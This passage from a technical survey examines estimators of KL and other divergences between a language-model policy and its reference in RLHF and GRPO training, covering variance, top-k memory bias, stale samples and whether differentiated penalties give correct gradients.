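Schulman tested the formulas on pairs of normal distributions. With a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the KL, while that of k2 and k3 was 1.42 times, and the bias of k2 was only 0.2 per cent of the KL. With a true KL of 0.5, the standard deviations of k1, k2 and k3 were much closer, at 2, 1.73 and 1.7 times the KL, and the bias of k2 was 25 per cent.

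For such normal distributions with KL divergence K, k1 has variance 2K and k3 has variance e^(2K) − 1 − 2K. k3 therefore has the lower variance only while K is below about 0.63 nats. At K = 10, the standard deviation is 4.5 for k1 and about 22,000 for k3.

Tang and Munos compared the formulas on a distribution over 100 outcomes. They drew the reference's logits from a standard normal distribution and added standard normal noise to get the policy's. They averaged each formula over n samples from the policy and repeated this 100 times to measure the mean squared error, which combines bias and variance. k2 and k3 had lower errors than k1 for small n, but k2's error levelled off for large n because of its bias. Overall, k3 was better than k1. The KL in this test is roughly half a nat, so the test covers only the range in which k3 does well.

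### k3 on each token or on the whole response

The log-ratio of a response is the sum of its token log-ratios, so k1 is the same number whether the program computes it per token or per response. This is not true of k3. Applied to each token and summed, its correction is a sum, Σₜ(1/rₜ − 1), where rₜ is the likelihood ratio of token t. Applied to the whole response, the correction is a product, 1/(r₁ · r₂ · … · r_T) − 1. Both versions are unbiased, but for 100 tokens of the running example their noise differs enormously:

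| Estimate from one response | Expected value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 19.3 | 5.5 |
| k3 on each token, summed | 19.3 | 2.0 |
| k3 on the whole-response ratio | 19.3 | 4.9 × 10⁹ |

For a typical response from the policy, 1/u is about 4 × 10⁻⁹, so the whole-response k3 is almost exactly k1 − 1. The missing nat comes from responses that are typical of the reference but very rare under the policy. Of the reference's responses, 98 per cent contain at most 60 yeses, compared with about four in a million of the policy's. The whole-response k3 is therefore about 1 nat too low in nearly every batch and far too high in a very rare one.

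Experiments with real models show the same pattern. Amini and colleagues took a GPT-2 model trained to write film reviews, used DPO to make its reviews positive, and sampled 4,000 responses to each of 512 prompts. k1 averaged 6.76 nats and the whole-response k3 averaged 6.28. Re, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* and got 6.69 and 6.47. The standard deviation of a single-response estimate was 3.32 nats for k1 and 35.67 for the whole-response k3.

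Amini and colleagues attribute the low average to numerical instability. But the policy rarely writes the negative reviews that the reference still favours, and their absence from the samples would be enough to lower the average. A batch average of k3 can be at most 1 nat below that of k1, and both gaps are within this limit.

Tuning λ does not fix the whole-response version of k3. The best λ for the 100-token example is almost zero, which reduces k3 to k1. In the first experiment, a fitted λ gave the same standard deviation as k1. In the repetition, it gave a standard deviation of 11.44 nats, still more than three times that of k1.

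### Exact next-token KL at sampled prefixes

The per-token k3 still depends on which token the policy happened to sample. Amini and colleagues remove this source of noise by replacing each log-ratio with its average over the whole vocabulary, which is the exact next-token KL at that prefix. The estimate from one response is

Σₜ KL(π(·|sₜ)‖π0(·|sₜ))

with prefixes sₜ from a response that the policy sampled. The technique is Rao–Blackwellisation, after a theorem about replacing an estimate with its conditional average. By the chain rule the result is unbiased, and it cannot be negative because no term can be. In the running example it gives 19.3 from any single response, with no error at all, because the next-token KL is the same at every prefix.

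For a single token position, a short argument proves that the variance never grows. Split the log-ratio into two parts, log rₜ = Kₜ + eₜ, where Kₜ is the exact KL at the prefix and eₜ is the deviation due to the token drawn. Given the prefix, eₜ averages to zero, so it is uncorrelated with Kₜ, and

Var(log rₜ) = Var(Kₜ) + E[eₜ²] ≥ Var(Kₜ)

Amini and colleagues state the same guarantee for the sum over a whole response, but there it is false. Their proof replaces the tokens of one response with tokens from independent copies, which loses the covariances between positions. With these included, the variance of k1 is

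Var(Σₜ Kₜ) + Σₜ E[eₜ²] + 2 · Σ over t < s of Cov(eₜ, Kₛ)

The last term is negative if tokens with a low log-ratio tend to lead to prefixes with a high KL. If it is negative enough, k1 has the lower variance.

Re and colleagues give a counterexample with two-token responses. The policy writes "ax" or "bx" with probability ½ each. The reference writes each of these with probability ¼, and "bz" with probability ½. Every response from the policy has the ratio 2, so k1 is always log 2 and has no variance. The Rao–Blackwellised estimate starts with the KL of the first token, ½ log(4/3). After "a" it adds nothing, since both models are certain of "x". After "b" it adds log 3, because the reference gives "x" probability ⅓. The estimate is therefore 0.14 or 1.24 with equal probability. Its mean is still log 2, but its standard deviation is 0.55. k1 avoids this variance because the low log-ratio of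 "b" offsets the high log-ratio of the "x" that follows.

In practice, k1 rarely has lower variance than the Rao–Blackwellised estimator. Re and colleagues compared the two in eight settings with 512 prompts each, and k1 had the lower variance on 1.5 per cent of the prompts. Most of these prompts came from one pair of models, Tülu-3 before and after DPO, where the share was 12.3 per cent.

The gains were often large. In the film-review experiment, Amini and colleagues found that the standard deviation fell from 0.16 to 0.11, which halves the variance. The repetition gave a drop from 3.32 to 2.05, equivalent to 2.6 times as many responses. (The two sets of figures differ by a factor of about 20, as they would if the first describe an average over all 512 prompts.)

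With responses of up to 256 tokens, the estimator's variance was 0.86 times that of k1 for the film-review model, 0.77 times for Tülu-3 and 0.32 times for a Gemma-2 model after three rounds of preference training. Between consecutive rounds of that training, the ratio was 0.06 to 0.11. The estimator reduces variance most when the models are close because the token noise eₜ shrinks in proportion to the change in probabilities, while the next-token KL shrinks with the square of that change.

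Re and colleagues also combine the two estimators as k1 − α · (k1 − RB), where RB is the Rao–Blackwellised value. With the best α, the variance never exceeds that of k1. On the prompts where the Rao–Blackwellised estimator did worse than k1, fitting α lowered the median variance from 1.13 to 0.97 times that of k1.

### Memory, and the bias from keeping only the top tokens

Running a model already produces scores for the whole vocabulary, so computing the exact next-token KL adds little computation, but storing those scores takes a lot of memory. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) calculate in *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* that the full scores of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model take 303,872 bytes per position at 16-bit precision. A batch of 64 responses of 500 tokens each would therefore take 9.7 GB for each model. The estimators k1 and k3 need only two log-probabilities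 per position.

Two methods compute the exact KL without storing the full scores. Zhao and colleagues process the vocabulary in blocks and keep only running totals. Khanbayov and Kurban store the model's last hidden state, which takes 8,192 bytes per position, and recompute the full scores from it when needed. Either method suits a frozen reference.

Keeping only the k most probable tokens takes 1,536 bytes per position at k = 256. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) trained small models to predict GPT-2 Small's output from its hidden states, and found that this cut peak memory from 16.3 to 4.7 GB. The paper cautions that its objective, which rescales the kept probabilities, is not a way to compute the full KL with fewer resources.

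An example from Khanbayov and Kurban shows the bias. There are twelve tokens, and the four kept ones have a total probability of 0.8 under the reference. The policy lowers this total to 0.4 and raises the total of the other eight from 0.2 to 0.6, without changing the proportions inside either group. The different treatments of the other eight tokens then give:

| Treatment of the other eight tokens | Reverse KL, KL(π‖π0) |
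|---|---|
| Include them all (exact) | 0.382 |
| Merge them into one outcome | 0.382 |
| Drop them and rescale the kept four | 0 |
| Drop them without rescaling | −0.277 |

For this case, Khanbayov and Kurban report a forward KL of 0.335, while the rescaled value is 0. The last row corresponds to a version that *ResOPD* (2026) analyses for distillation. This version can be negative, so it isn't a divergence.

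Merging is exact here only because the policy changed all eight tokens by the same factor. Otherwise it gives a lower bound, which can be very loose. Suppose the kept tokens cover 98 per cent of the reference's probability, and the policy raises one of the merged tokens from one in a million to one in a hundred, taking the probability from the kept tokens. The exact reverse KL is 0.082, but the merged value is 0.002.

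The share of probability that the kept tokens cover is therefore a poor guide to the bias. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) uses this share to justify k = 16, which retains most of the teacher's probability and takes 144 MiB per batch. Its forward KL gives little weight to tokens that are rare under the teacher. A reverse KL penalty weights tokens by the policy's probability, so the kept set should include the tokens the policy favours.

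*Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reduces the risk by always keeping the sampled token. It also gives a version that merges all the other tokens. This version needs only the probabilities a training program already stores, and it too is a lower bound.

Random sampling can reduce memory without this bias. *Sparse Logit Sampling* (2025) does this for distillation by replacing the teacher's full distribution with a sparse random one that equals it on average. To estimate the value of a reverse KL penalty, a program can draw several tokens from the policy's next-token distribution at each prefix and average their k3 values. This estimate is unbiased, and drawing more tokens reduces its noise.

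### Divergences that average a product of ratios

For most other f-divergences, the whole-response estimate averages a function of u itself, which is a product of hundreds of token ratios. Chi-squared, defined as the average of (u − 1)² under the reference, simplifies to the average of u − 1 under the policy.

The number of responses an estimate needs is the variance of one sample divided by the square of the allowed standard error. In the running example at 100 tokens, the allowed standard error is 10 per cent of the true value.

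For KL, each token adds 0.193 to the mean of k1 and 0.307 to its variance. Over 100 tokens, the ratio of the variance to the squared mean is 30.7/19.3² = 0.083. Dividing by 0.01 gives 8.3, so nine responses are enough.

For chi-squared, the average of u under the policy is (0.8 · 1.6 + 0.2 · 0.4)¹⁰⁰ = 1.36¹⁰⁰, and the average of u² is (0.8 · 1.6² + 0.2 · 0.4²)¹⁰⁰ = 2.08¹⁰⁰. The ratio of the variance to the squared mean is about (2.08/1.36²)¹⁰⁰ = 1.125¹⁰⁰, or 125,000. Dividing this by 0.01 gives 1.25 × 10⁷ responses.

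| Response length | Responses needed for KL (k1) | Responses needed for chi-squared |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 83 | 250 |
| 50 tokens | 17 | 35,000 |
| 100 tokens | 9 | 1.3 × 10⁷ |
| 200 tokens | 5 | 1.6 × 10¹² |

Longer responses make the KL easier to estimate in relative terms, because the sum of per-token log-ratios grows faster than its noise. The number of responses needed to estimate chi-squared, however, doubles about every six tokens. These figures are for responses sampled from the policy. Chi-squared is defined as an expectation over the reference, and estimating it from reference samples would take about 10²⁷ responses at a length of 100 tokens.

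The source of the samples matters just as much for forward KL, KL(π0‖π), which is the average log-ratio over the reference's responses. At 100 tokens, about ten responses from the reference are enough to estimate it. Estimating it from the policy's responses requires weighting each one by 1/u and takes more than 10²⁰ responses.

The error in an estimate from too few responses is usually hard to detect. A typical 100-token response from the policy has u of about 2 × 10⁸, while the true chi-squared is 2 × 10¹³, so most batches give similar estimates that are far too low. Taking the logarithm, as a Rényi divergence does, reduces the error but doesn't remove it. The true value of log(1 + chi-squared) is 30.7, but the estimate from a single response is log u, which averages 19.3, the KL. The expected estimate rises slowly towards 30.7 as the batch grows.

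Software for monitoring training handles these products in ways that change the quantity being estimated. For example, verl, a reinforcement learning library from ByteDance, reports a chi-squared diagnostic for the mismatch between the policy and the model that generated the samples. It limits exponentials to between e⁻²⁰ and e²⁰, which in the running example would keep any average of u below 5 × 10⁸.

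Swift's documentation page *training inference mismatch* defines a "sequence-level" chi-squared that uses the geometric mean of the token ratios instead of their product, which puts it on the same scale as the token-level value. But for responses of a fixed length T of two or more tokens, this diagnostic can't be positive on average. It is the average of u^(2/T) − 1, where u is the whole-response ratio. Since u averages 1 over responses from the generating model, u^(2/T) averages at most 1 by Jensen's inequality. If the reference in the running example had generated the samples, the diagnostic would average −0.35 at 100 tokens, while the token-level chi-squared would be 0.36.

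### Bounded divergences and what their estimates lose

Total variation can be estimated from few responses because no single response can contribute much to the estimate. It is the average, over the policy's responses, of 1 − 1/u when u is above 1 and 0 otherwise, where u is the policy's probability of the response divided by the reference model's. Each value lies between 0 and 1, so the standard deviation is at most ½, and 25 responses give a standard error of at most 0.1 at any response length.

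Jensen–Shannon divergence can be estimated in a similar way if half the responses come from each model. Each response contributes log 2 minus the uncertainty that remains about which model wrote it, a number between 0 and log 2. The estimate of squared Hellinger distance also has bounded variance, for a slightly different reason. It averages 1/√u over the policy's responses, where u is the policy's probability of a response divided by the reference model's. The square of 1/√u has a mean of exactly 1, so its variance cannot exceed 1.

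These estimates take little compute, but they stop distinguishing one policy from another as responses get longer. The policy in the running example gives "yes" a probability of 0.8. If a second policy gives it 0.9, the KL from the reference at 100 tokens is 19.3 for the first policy and 36.8 for the second. Total variation is 0.999 for the first and above 0.99999 for the second, and almost every sampled response contributes 1.000 under either. A batch of 25 would show that both policies are easy to tell from the reference, but not which has moved further from it.

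The token-level sums of total variation and Jensen–Shannon are easy to estimate too, and they avoid both the product and the ceiling.

### Samples from an older model

Every formula so far assumes that the policy in the ratio also drew the tokens. In practice, an algorithm often generates a batch with the behaviour policy μ and then updates the policy several times on the same batch. After the first update, the averages run over the wrong distribution. For k1, the expected value becomes

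E_μ[log(π/π0)] = KL(μ‖π0) − KL(μ‖π)

which can be negative. k3 also loses its guarantee, because 1/u − 1 averages to zero only under π.

Suppose μ gave "yes" probability 0.7 in the running example, and training has since moved the policy to 0.8. The true KL per token is 0.193. On tokens from μ, k1 averages 0.054, which is too low, and the per-token k3 averages 0.242, which is too high. The exact next-token KL is still 0.193, because the program averages over the policy's current probabilities rather than over sampled tokens. If the KL varied between prefixes, this estimate would also be biased, because the prefixes come from μ.

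The documentation for PyTorch's *k3_kl_token_estimate*, which computes the per-token k3, also states that the result is unbiased only when the tokens are sampled from the distribution whose probabilities appear in the formula. For tokens from any other source, such as a stored dataset or a sampler that uses a different temperature or discards unlikely choices, the sum is still nonnegative but does not estimate the KL in either direction.

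Amini and colleagues point out a related substitution in open-source PPO code, where the log-ratio to the reference π0 uses μ, the policy that generated the batch, in place of the current policy π. Even with correctly weighted samples, this log-ratio averages KL(π‖π0) − KL(π‖μ), so it underestimates the penalty by KL(π‖μ), which measures how far the policy has moved since generating the batch.

Multiplying each response's estimate by π(y|x)/μ(y|x) removes the bias, but this weight is also a product of token ratios, and *VESPO* (2026) notes that its variance grows exponentially with length. In the example, the squared weight averages 1.048¹⁰⁰, or about 105, so 1,000 responses from μ give an estimate roughly as precise as 10 from the policy would.

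The exact next-token KL at each position needs only the probability ratio of its own prefix, π(s|x)/μ(s|x), as a weight, rather than the ratio of the whole response, because the ratios for later tokens average to 1. With these weights, 1,000 responses have an effective sample size of about 630 after ten tokens and about 100 after 50.

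## Estimating the gradient of a penalty

An optimiser uses only the gradient of a penalty, which is the rate at which the penalty changes with each of the model's weights. Training libraries compute this gradient by automatic differentiation. For reverse KL, KL(π‖π0), sampling tokens from the policy, adding k1 or k3 to the loss and differentiating gives the wrong gradient on average, even though the values of k1 and k3 are correct on average. Differentiating k2 gives the right gradient on average, although its value is biased.

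### The policy appears in two places

Reverse KL is the sum Σ_y π(y) · log(π(y)/π0(y)), where the policy π appears both as the weight and inside the logarithm. A sampled estimate averages only the log ratio over a batch drawn from π, so the weights are represented by the frequencies of outcomes in the batch. Automatic differentiation treats the batch as fixed data, so it does not differentiate through the weights.

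The product rule gives the missing part. If g(y) is any estimate that depends on the policy, then

∇E_π[g(y)] = E_π[∇g(y)] + E_π[g(y) · ∇log π(y)]

The vector ∇log π(y) is called the score of y, and a small step along it makes y more probable. Differentiating the batch average of g(y) gives only the average of ∇g(y). The full gradient also includes the score-function term, which arises because changing the policy changes how often it draws each outcome.

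The score averages to zero under the policy, because the probabilities always add up to one and raising some must lower others. For reverse KL, g is log u, where u = π(y)/π0(y). The reference is frozen, so ∇log u is just the score, which averages to zero. This leaves

∇KL(π‖π0) = E_π[log u · ∇log π(y)]

The whole gradient of reverse KL comes from the score-function term, which is exactly the part that differentiating a batch leaves out.

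### Differentiating k1, k2 and k3

Tang and Munos work out what each estimator gives when a program differentiates it as a loss.

- **k1 = log u.** The gradient is the score, so it averages to zero and there is no penalty at all.
- **k2 = ½(log u)².** The gradient is log u · ∇log π(y), the correct one for reverse KL.
- **k3 = log u + 1/u − 1.** The gradient is (1 − 1/u) · ∇log π(y). The score by itself averages to zero. Multiplying by 1/u = π0/π turns an average over the policy into an average over the reference, which leaves −E_π0[∇log π(y)]. This is the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π0‖π).

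In the running example, the policy gives "yes" probability 0.8 and the reference gives it 0.5. Suppose a single weight, the log-odds of "yes", controls the policy. The score is then 0.2 if the token is "yes" and −0.8 if it is "no". The true gradient is 0.222 for reverse KL and 0.300 for forward KL.

| Differentiated loss | If the token is "yes" | If the token is "no" | Average | Standard deviation |
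|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.200 | −0.800 | 0 | 0.400 |
| k2 | 0.094 | 0.733 | 0.222 | 0.256 |
| k3 | 0.075 | 1.200 | 0.300 | 0.450 |

Of the three estimators, only k1 has gradient noise that does not shrink as the policy approaches the reference. Its gradient pushes down the probability of every sampled token with the same coefficient, and these pushes cancel only on average.

The forward KL in the k3 gradient comes entirely from the correction 1/u − 1. Tang and Munos point out that multiplying this correction by λ also multiplies the average gradient by λ, so λ sets the strength of the penalty even though it doesn't change the average value of the estimate.

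Both KLs are zero only when the models agree, so either gradient moves the policy toward the reference. When the objective includes a reward, however, the two penalties lead to different policies. Under forward KL, the optimal policy gives response y probability π0(y) · β/(λ* − reward), where the constant λ* makes the probabilities add up to one. For example, if two responses are equally probable under the reference, their rewards are 1 and 0, and β = 0.1, the response with reward 0 has probability 4.8 per cent under the forward KL penalty and 0.005 per cent under reverse KL.

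Tang and Munos confirmed this on a policy over 100 outcomes, with four samples per update. When they descended the k1 gradient, the KL drifted upwards. The k3 gradient reduced the KL, but more slowly than the correct gradient did. When they added a reward and increased the number of samples, the correct gradient brought the policy ever closer to the reverse KL optimum. The k3 gradient left it at a fixed distance from that optimum and brought it closer to the forward KL optimum instead.

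### In the loss or in the reward

A program can also subtract the estimate from the response's reward without differentiating it. A policy-gradient algorithm multiplies the reward by the score, so this includes the score-function term but omits the derivative of the estimate itself. Early RLHF with PPO used k1 in the reward. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning, popularised k3 in the loss. It samples several responses to a prompt, rates each one relative to the others, and adds a per-token k3 penalty.

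Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, derived the average gradient for both estimators in both places and then trained models with each combination:

| Estimate | Place | Average gradient | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Reverse KL of the whole response | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | Zero | Often unstable |
| k3 | Reward | Reverse KL of the whole response, minus token-level forward KL | Collapsed |
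| k3 | Loss | Token-level forward KL | Stable |

k3 in the reward is the odd case, because it can push the policy away from the reference. In the running example, k3 is 0.095 for "yes" and 0.584 for "no". Multiplying by the scores and averaging gives −0.078, where the correct gradient is +0.222, so a policy that descends it writes "yes" even more often. The explanation is simple enough. k3 is large for tokens that the policy has made too rare, and charging the policy each time it writes one makes them rarer still.

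Adding the same estimate to both the loss and the reward recovers the full gradient for k1 and k3 if the samples come from the current policy.

For a general whole-response f-divergence, the two parts combine into E_π[f′(u) · ∇log π(y)], so the number to subtract from the reward is β · f′(u). For reverse KL, f′(u) is log u + 1. The constant averages out, so k1 serves both as an estimate of the value and as a reward penalty. For other f-divergences, the same quantity cannot serve as both. In the f-DPO paper's PPO runs, f(u)/u would have given the wrong gradient as a fixed number in the reward, even though its average is the correct value of the divergence.

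Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,500 mathematics problems, with five responses per prompt and β between 0.05 and 1. With k3 in the reward, both models collapsed partly or completely at every β. With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β but one. Training was smooth with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss, and k1 in the reward gave the better models. At β = 0.05, its average relative advantage over k3 in the loss for Qwen was 6 per cent on mathematics and 19 per cent on college physics, chemistry and biology, which were not in its training data. For Llama, the advantage was 16 per cent on mathematics and 4 per cent on the sciences.

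In a further test on Qwen, every combination with an unbiased gradient, including k3 in both the reward and the loss, beat k3 in the loss alone. As the derivation predicts, the forward KL stayed lower with k3 in the loss alone. However, raising β lowered accuracy, and a 4-billion-parameter model did best on a code-reasoning task with no penalty, so these results don't show that a penalty was worth using.

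The penalty did help in asynchronous training, where a separate process writes responses with older copies of the policy. There, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss both kept a 4-billion-parameter model stable on number puzzles, while training without a penalty was unstable. No combination has an unbiased gradient in that setting, so this result supports penalizing divergence from the reference more than it supports a particular formula.

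### Normalising the reward after adding the penalty

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, also put the reverse KL penalty in the reward, and all three of their models collapsed. Shah and colleagues probably got a different result because they compared each response with the average of the others in its group, while standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation.

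If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, its standard deviation on a prompt that the policy solves with probability p is √(p(1 − p)). Yao and colleagues show that dividing by it changes the objective from p to 2 arcsin √p. If the reward already includes the penalty, the division also rescales the penalty. If we ignore the penalty's own contribution to the standard deviation, its effective strength is 2β on a prompt that the policy solves half the time and about 10β on one it solves 1% of the time.

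The worst case is a group in which all responses fail or all succeed. In ordinary GRPO, the rewards in such a group produce no gradient because they are equal. With the penalty inside the reward, the rewards differ only by β times the differences in log-ratio, and dividing by their standard deviation cancels β. The group then trains the policy at full strength on the penalty alone, however small β is. If the policy solves a prompt 90 per cent of the time, all responses fail or all succeed in 59 per cent of groups of five.

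Yao and colleagues avoid the problem by normalising the original reward and subtracting the penalty afterwards.

### A token's effect on later tokens

So far, y could be a single token or a whole response. Most training code applies the formulas to each token and sums the results, which introduces a second error even when each token's gradient is correct.

Let rₜ be the likelihood ratio of token t and sₜ its prefix. The log-ratio of a response is a sum over tokens, and so is its score, so the gradient of the whole-response reverse KL is the average of

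(Σⱼ log rⱼ) · (Σₜ ∇log π(yₜ|sₜ))

Multiplying out gives one product for every pair of positions. If j is earlier than t, log rⱼ is already settled when the policy draws token t, and the score of token t averages to zero, so the product drops out. The rest is the cost-to-go form:

Σₜ (log rₜ + log rₜ₊₁ + … + log r_T) · ∇log π(yₜ|sₜ)

In the gradient of the sequence-level penalty, the term for token t is weighted by the sum of its own log-ratio, log rₜ, and those of all later tokens. The later log-ratios are included because token t affects which prefixes come next, and the two models disagree much more after some prefixes than after others. A per-token loss includes only log rₜ.

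A per-token loss omits each token's effect on later divergence, which can be the larger part of the gradient. Suppose the policy opens with "yes" 60 per cent of the time and "no" otherwise, while the reference opens with each half the time. After "yes" the policy's continuation diverges from the reference by 5 nats, and after "no" it matches exactly. With respect to the log-odds of the opening token, the per-token gradient is 0.24 · log 1.5 = 0.10, and the effect on the rest of the response adds 0.24 · 5 = 1.2. The per-token loss therefore gives about a thirteenth of the full gradient for the opening token.

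When k2 is the loss, its gradient depends on whether the log-ratios are squared before or after they are summed. Differentiating the square of the sum, ½(Σₜ log rₜ)², gives the full product above, so the gradient is correct. Differentiating the sum of squares, Σₜ ½(log rₜ)², gives only the per-token part. However, the sum of squares is the better estimate of the KL's value. For 100 tokens of the running example, the true KL is 19.3, the sum of squares averages 17.2, and the square of the sum averages 201, about ten times too large.

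*Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025) uses the squared estimator, k2, for diffusion language models, which do not generate text from left to right and provide only a bound on a response's log-probability. k3 would require exponentiating a difference in log-probability over a whole response, which is unstable. k2 also performed better than k1 and k3 in an experiment on Sudoku puzzles.

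Leaving out the later tokens also means that the remaining update is not the gradient of any function. In a two-token response, let a be the probability that the first token is "yes", and b the probability that the second is "yes" given that the first was. Let K be the token-level KL in either direction. The per-token update has component K′(a) for a, whatever b is, and a · K′(b) for b, because the policy reaches that prefix with probability a. If these were the partial derivatives of one function, the derivative of the first with respect to b would equal the derivative of the second with respect to a. These derivatives are 0 and K′(b), which is generally nonzero.

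When the prefixes are sampled from the policy, the gradient of the per-token k3 loss is not the gradient of any sequence-level divergence. Tang and Munos reach this conclusion more directly, since k3 gives the forward KL at each token, but a forward KL over whole responses needs prefixes sampled from the reference. The problem disappears if the prefixes come from a fixed source, because the policy then doesn't influence them. Shah and colleagues warn that updates that don't follow the gradient of any function may not settle near an optimum, though using k3 in the loss was stable in their runs.

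### The same correction for other divergences

Yao and colleagues prove the general result for any penalty that adds up token-level f-divergences along the policy's own responses. They write the generator in terms of π0/π. With the ratio the other way up, as in the generators above, the weight on ∇log π(yₜ|sₜ) is

f′(rₜ) + Σ over later tokens j of f(rⱼ)/rⱼ

The quantity f(rⱼ)/rⱼ is a one-sample estimate of the token-level divergence at position j, divided by rⱼ because the policy drew the token.

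| Token-level penalty | Current token, f′(r) | Each later token, f(r)/r |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | log r + 1 | log r |
| Forward KL | −1/r | −(log r)/r |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ log(2r/(1 + r)) | ½[log r − (1 + 1/r) log((1 + r)/2)] |
| Total variation | ½ if r > 1, −½ if r < 1 | ½∣1 − 1/r∣ |
| Chi-squared | 2(r − 1) | (r − 1)²/r |

(The theorem assumes a differentiable generator, so total variation needs a convention at r = 1.)

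Exact sums over the vocabulary can replace the one-sample values for later positions, as in the Rao–Blackwellised estimate.

This is also the gradient of the whole-response divergence only for reverse KL. For the other divergences, it is the full gradient of the token sum, which is a different penalty. The whole-response gradient would instead multiply every token's score by the same f′(u), where u is the product of all the token ratios.

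With k3 as the token penalty, the current token contributes log r to the gradient weight, and later tokens contribute their k3 values. The resulting gradient estimate is unbiased for reverse KL. Differentiating k3 directly gives a different weight, 1 − 1/r.

### Repairing k3 with an importance ratio

GRPO usually makes several updates on one batch from the behaviour policy μ, and the standard repair for stale samples is to multiply each token's estimate by the ratio π/μ. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) does this to the k3 penalty. The ratio depends on the policy as well, so the library differentiates it along with k3, and the product rule gives

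(π/μ) · [k3 + 1 − 1/r] · ∇log π = (π/μ) · log r · ∇log π

The terms in 1/r cancel, so the repaired loss has the gradient of the token-level reverse KL, whereas plain k3 has that of the forward KL. This holds even on the first update after sampling, when the importance ratio is 1 for every token, because the ratio's derivative is not zero. Correcting for stale data therefore also changes the direction of the KL.

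According to the technical report, DeepSeek made the change because plain k3 puts an unbounded weight on raising the probability of tokens that the policy has made far rarer than the reference does. If the reference gives a token probability 0.1 and the policy gives it 0.0001, the weight is 1 − 1/r = −999 with plain k3 and log r = −6.9 after the change. DeepSeek found that the large weights made updates noisy, degraded later samples and destabilised training. It also found that performance on mathematics was better with a weak penalty or none.

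According to Yao and colleagues, verl takes another approach, reporting the k3 value but backpropagating the k2 gradient. Neither approach restores the gradient term for a token's effect on later tokens. The ratio corrects for which model drew each token, but this term is missing even when π and μ are identical.

### A bug or a design choice

Tang and Munos call the forward KL in k3 losses a bug. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, treat the direction of the KL as one of several design choices. They show that k3 is the single-sample form of the unnormalised KL, which extends the ordinary KL to quantities that need not sum to one. They also derive a loss with the correct gradient for each direction.

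Zhang and colleagues use a forward KL, KL(μ‖π), where μ is the policy that generated the batch and is refreshed as training proceeds. This is a legitimate choice. Samples from μ do not depend on π, so the gradient has no score-function term to omit and automatic differentiation computes it correctly. The GRPO objective instead contains a reverse KL to a frozen reference, and Zhang and colleagues themselves object that GRPO's loss lacks the importance ratio and so does not follow the gradient of that objective.

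Neither forward nor reverse KL was consistently better in their tests. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and measured accuracy on two years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition with only 30 problems each year. With fully differentiated losses, the best scores during training were 61.8 per cent for forward KL and 52.6 for reverse KL on the 2024 problems, and 48.7 and 49.4 on the 2025 problems. With a version that weights scores directly, forward KL was also ahead on 2024 and reverse KL on 2025, by about two points each time.

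Tang and Munos found that the direction of the KL divergence made little difference when the policy stayed close to its reference. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on 7,500 mathematics problems, rewarding it for matching the answer. At β = 0.001, the k3 loss and the correct gradient gave about the same reward for a given KL. Using k1 in the loss gave the least reward, as expected, because the gradient of that penalty is zero on average.

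Shah and colleagues used the same problems and a similar Llama model but found a gap between k3 in the loss and k1 in the reward. Both results can be right, because they used a β at least 50 times larger and compared accuracy at equal β, whereas Tang and Munos compared reward at equal KL. At equal β, the two penalties may keep the policy at different distances from the reference policy.

The direction mattered a great deal in distillation. Tang and Munos trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter model that it initially differed from greatly. With per-token losses, the correct gradient steadily reduced the reverse KL, while k3 made little progress. Measuring reverse KL favours the correct gradient, since k3 minimises a different quantity, but the result still shows how much the two can differ.

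It seems fairer to call existing GRPO code buggy, because its gradient is that of a different penalty from the one in its formula. Someone can choose to use forward KL, but should then take prefixes from a fixed source or include the penalty on later tokens, and should not reuse a β tuned for reverse KL.

### When the later tokens are worth their noise

Adding the penalties on later tokens makes the gradient estimate noisier. The running example is the worst case because every prefix has the same KL, so those penalties don't change the average gradient. For 100 tokens, with one log-odds weight shared by all positions, the true gradient is 22.2 and every estimate below is unbiased.

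| Gradient estimate from one response | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| Per-token log-ratios only | 2.6 |
| Cost-to-go, minus the expected remaining KL | 16 |
| Whole-response log-ratio, minus its average | 31 |
| Cost-to-go | 45 |
| Whole-response log-ratio | 80 |

The plain cost-to-go needs about 300 times as many responses to match the precision of the per-token estimate. Subtracting the expected remaining KL as a baseline reduces this to about 40 times as many, but that baseline is hard to obtain for each prefix. Yao and colleagues tried a crude one, the batch's average KL per token times the number of tokens left, for a k3 version of their method. On a standard set of mathematics problems, the share solved at least once in 16 attempts fell from 84.8 to 68.3 per cent.

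In reinforcement learning, the extra noise is often small compared with the noise from the reward, which also multiplies the score of the whole response. A pass/fail reward with even odds has a standard deviation of 0.5. With β = 0.01, the scaled log-ratio of a 100-token response in the example has a standard deviation of 0.055. At 8,192 tokens, the length limit in the experiments by Yao and colleagues, the standard deviation would be 0.5, as large as the reward's.

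Near the optimum, the later tokens can reduce the total noise. Yao and colleagues note that the best policy under a reverse KL penalty makes the reward minus β · log u the same for every response. Subtracting that common value makes the whole-response weight zero for every sample. A per-token loss lacks this cancellation, so the noise from the reward remains.

Distillation is the clearest case for including the later tokens. It has no reward to drown out the noise, and a student far from its teacher can easily generate text on which the two disagree more. In the 70-to-8-billion distillation, the whole-response gradient reduced the KL faster than the best per-token loss. Subtracting the average log-ratio of the other responses sped this up further, as did using the cost-to-go form. The per-token loss already had the correct direction, so the gain comes only from including the later tokens.

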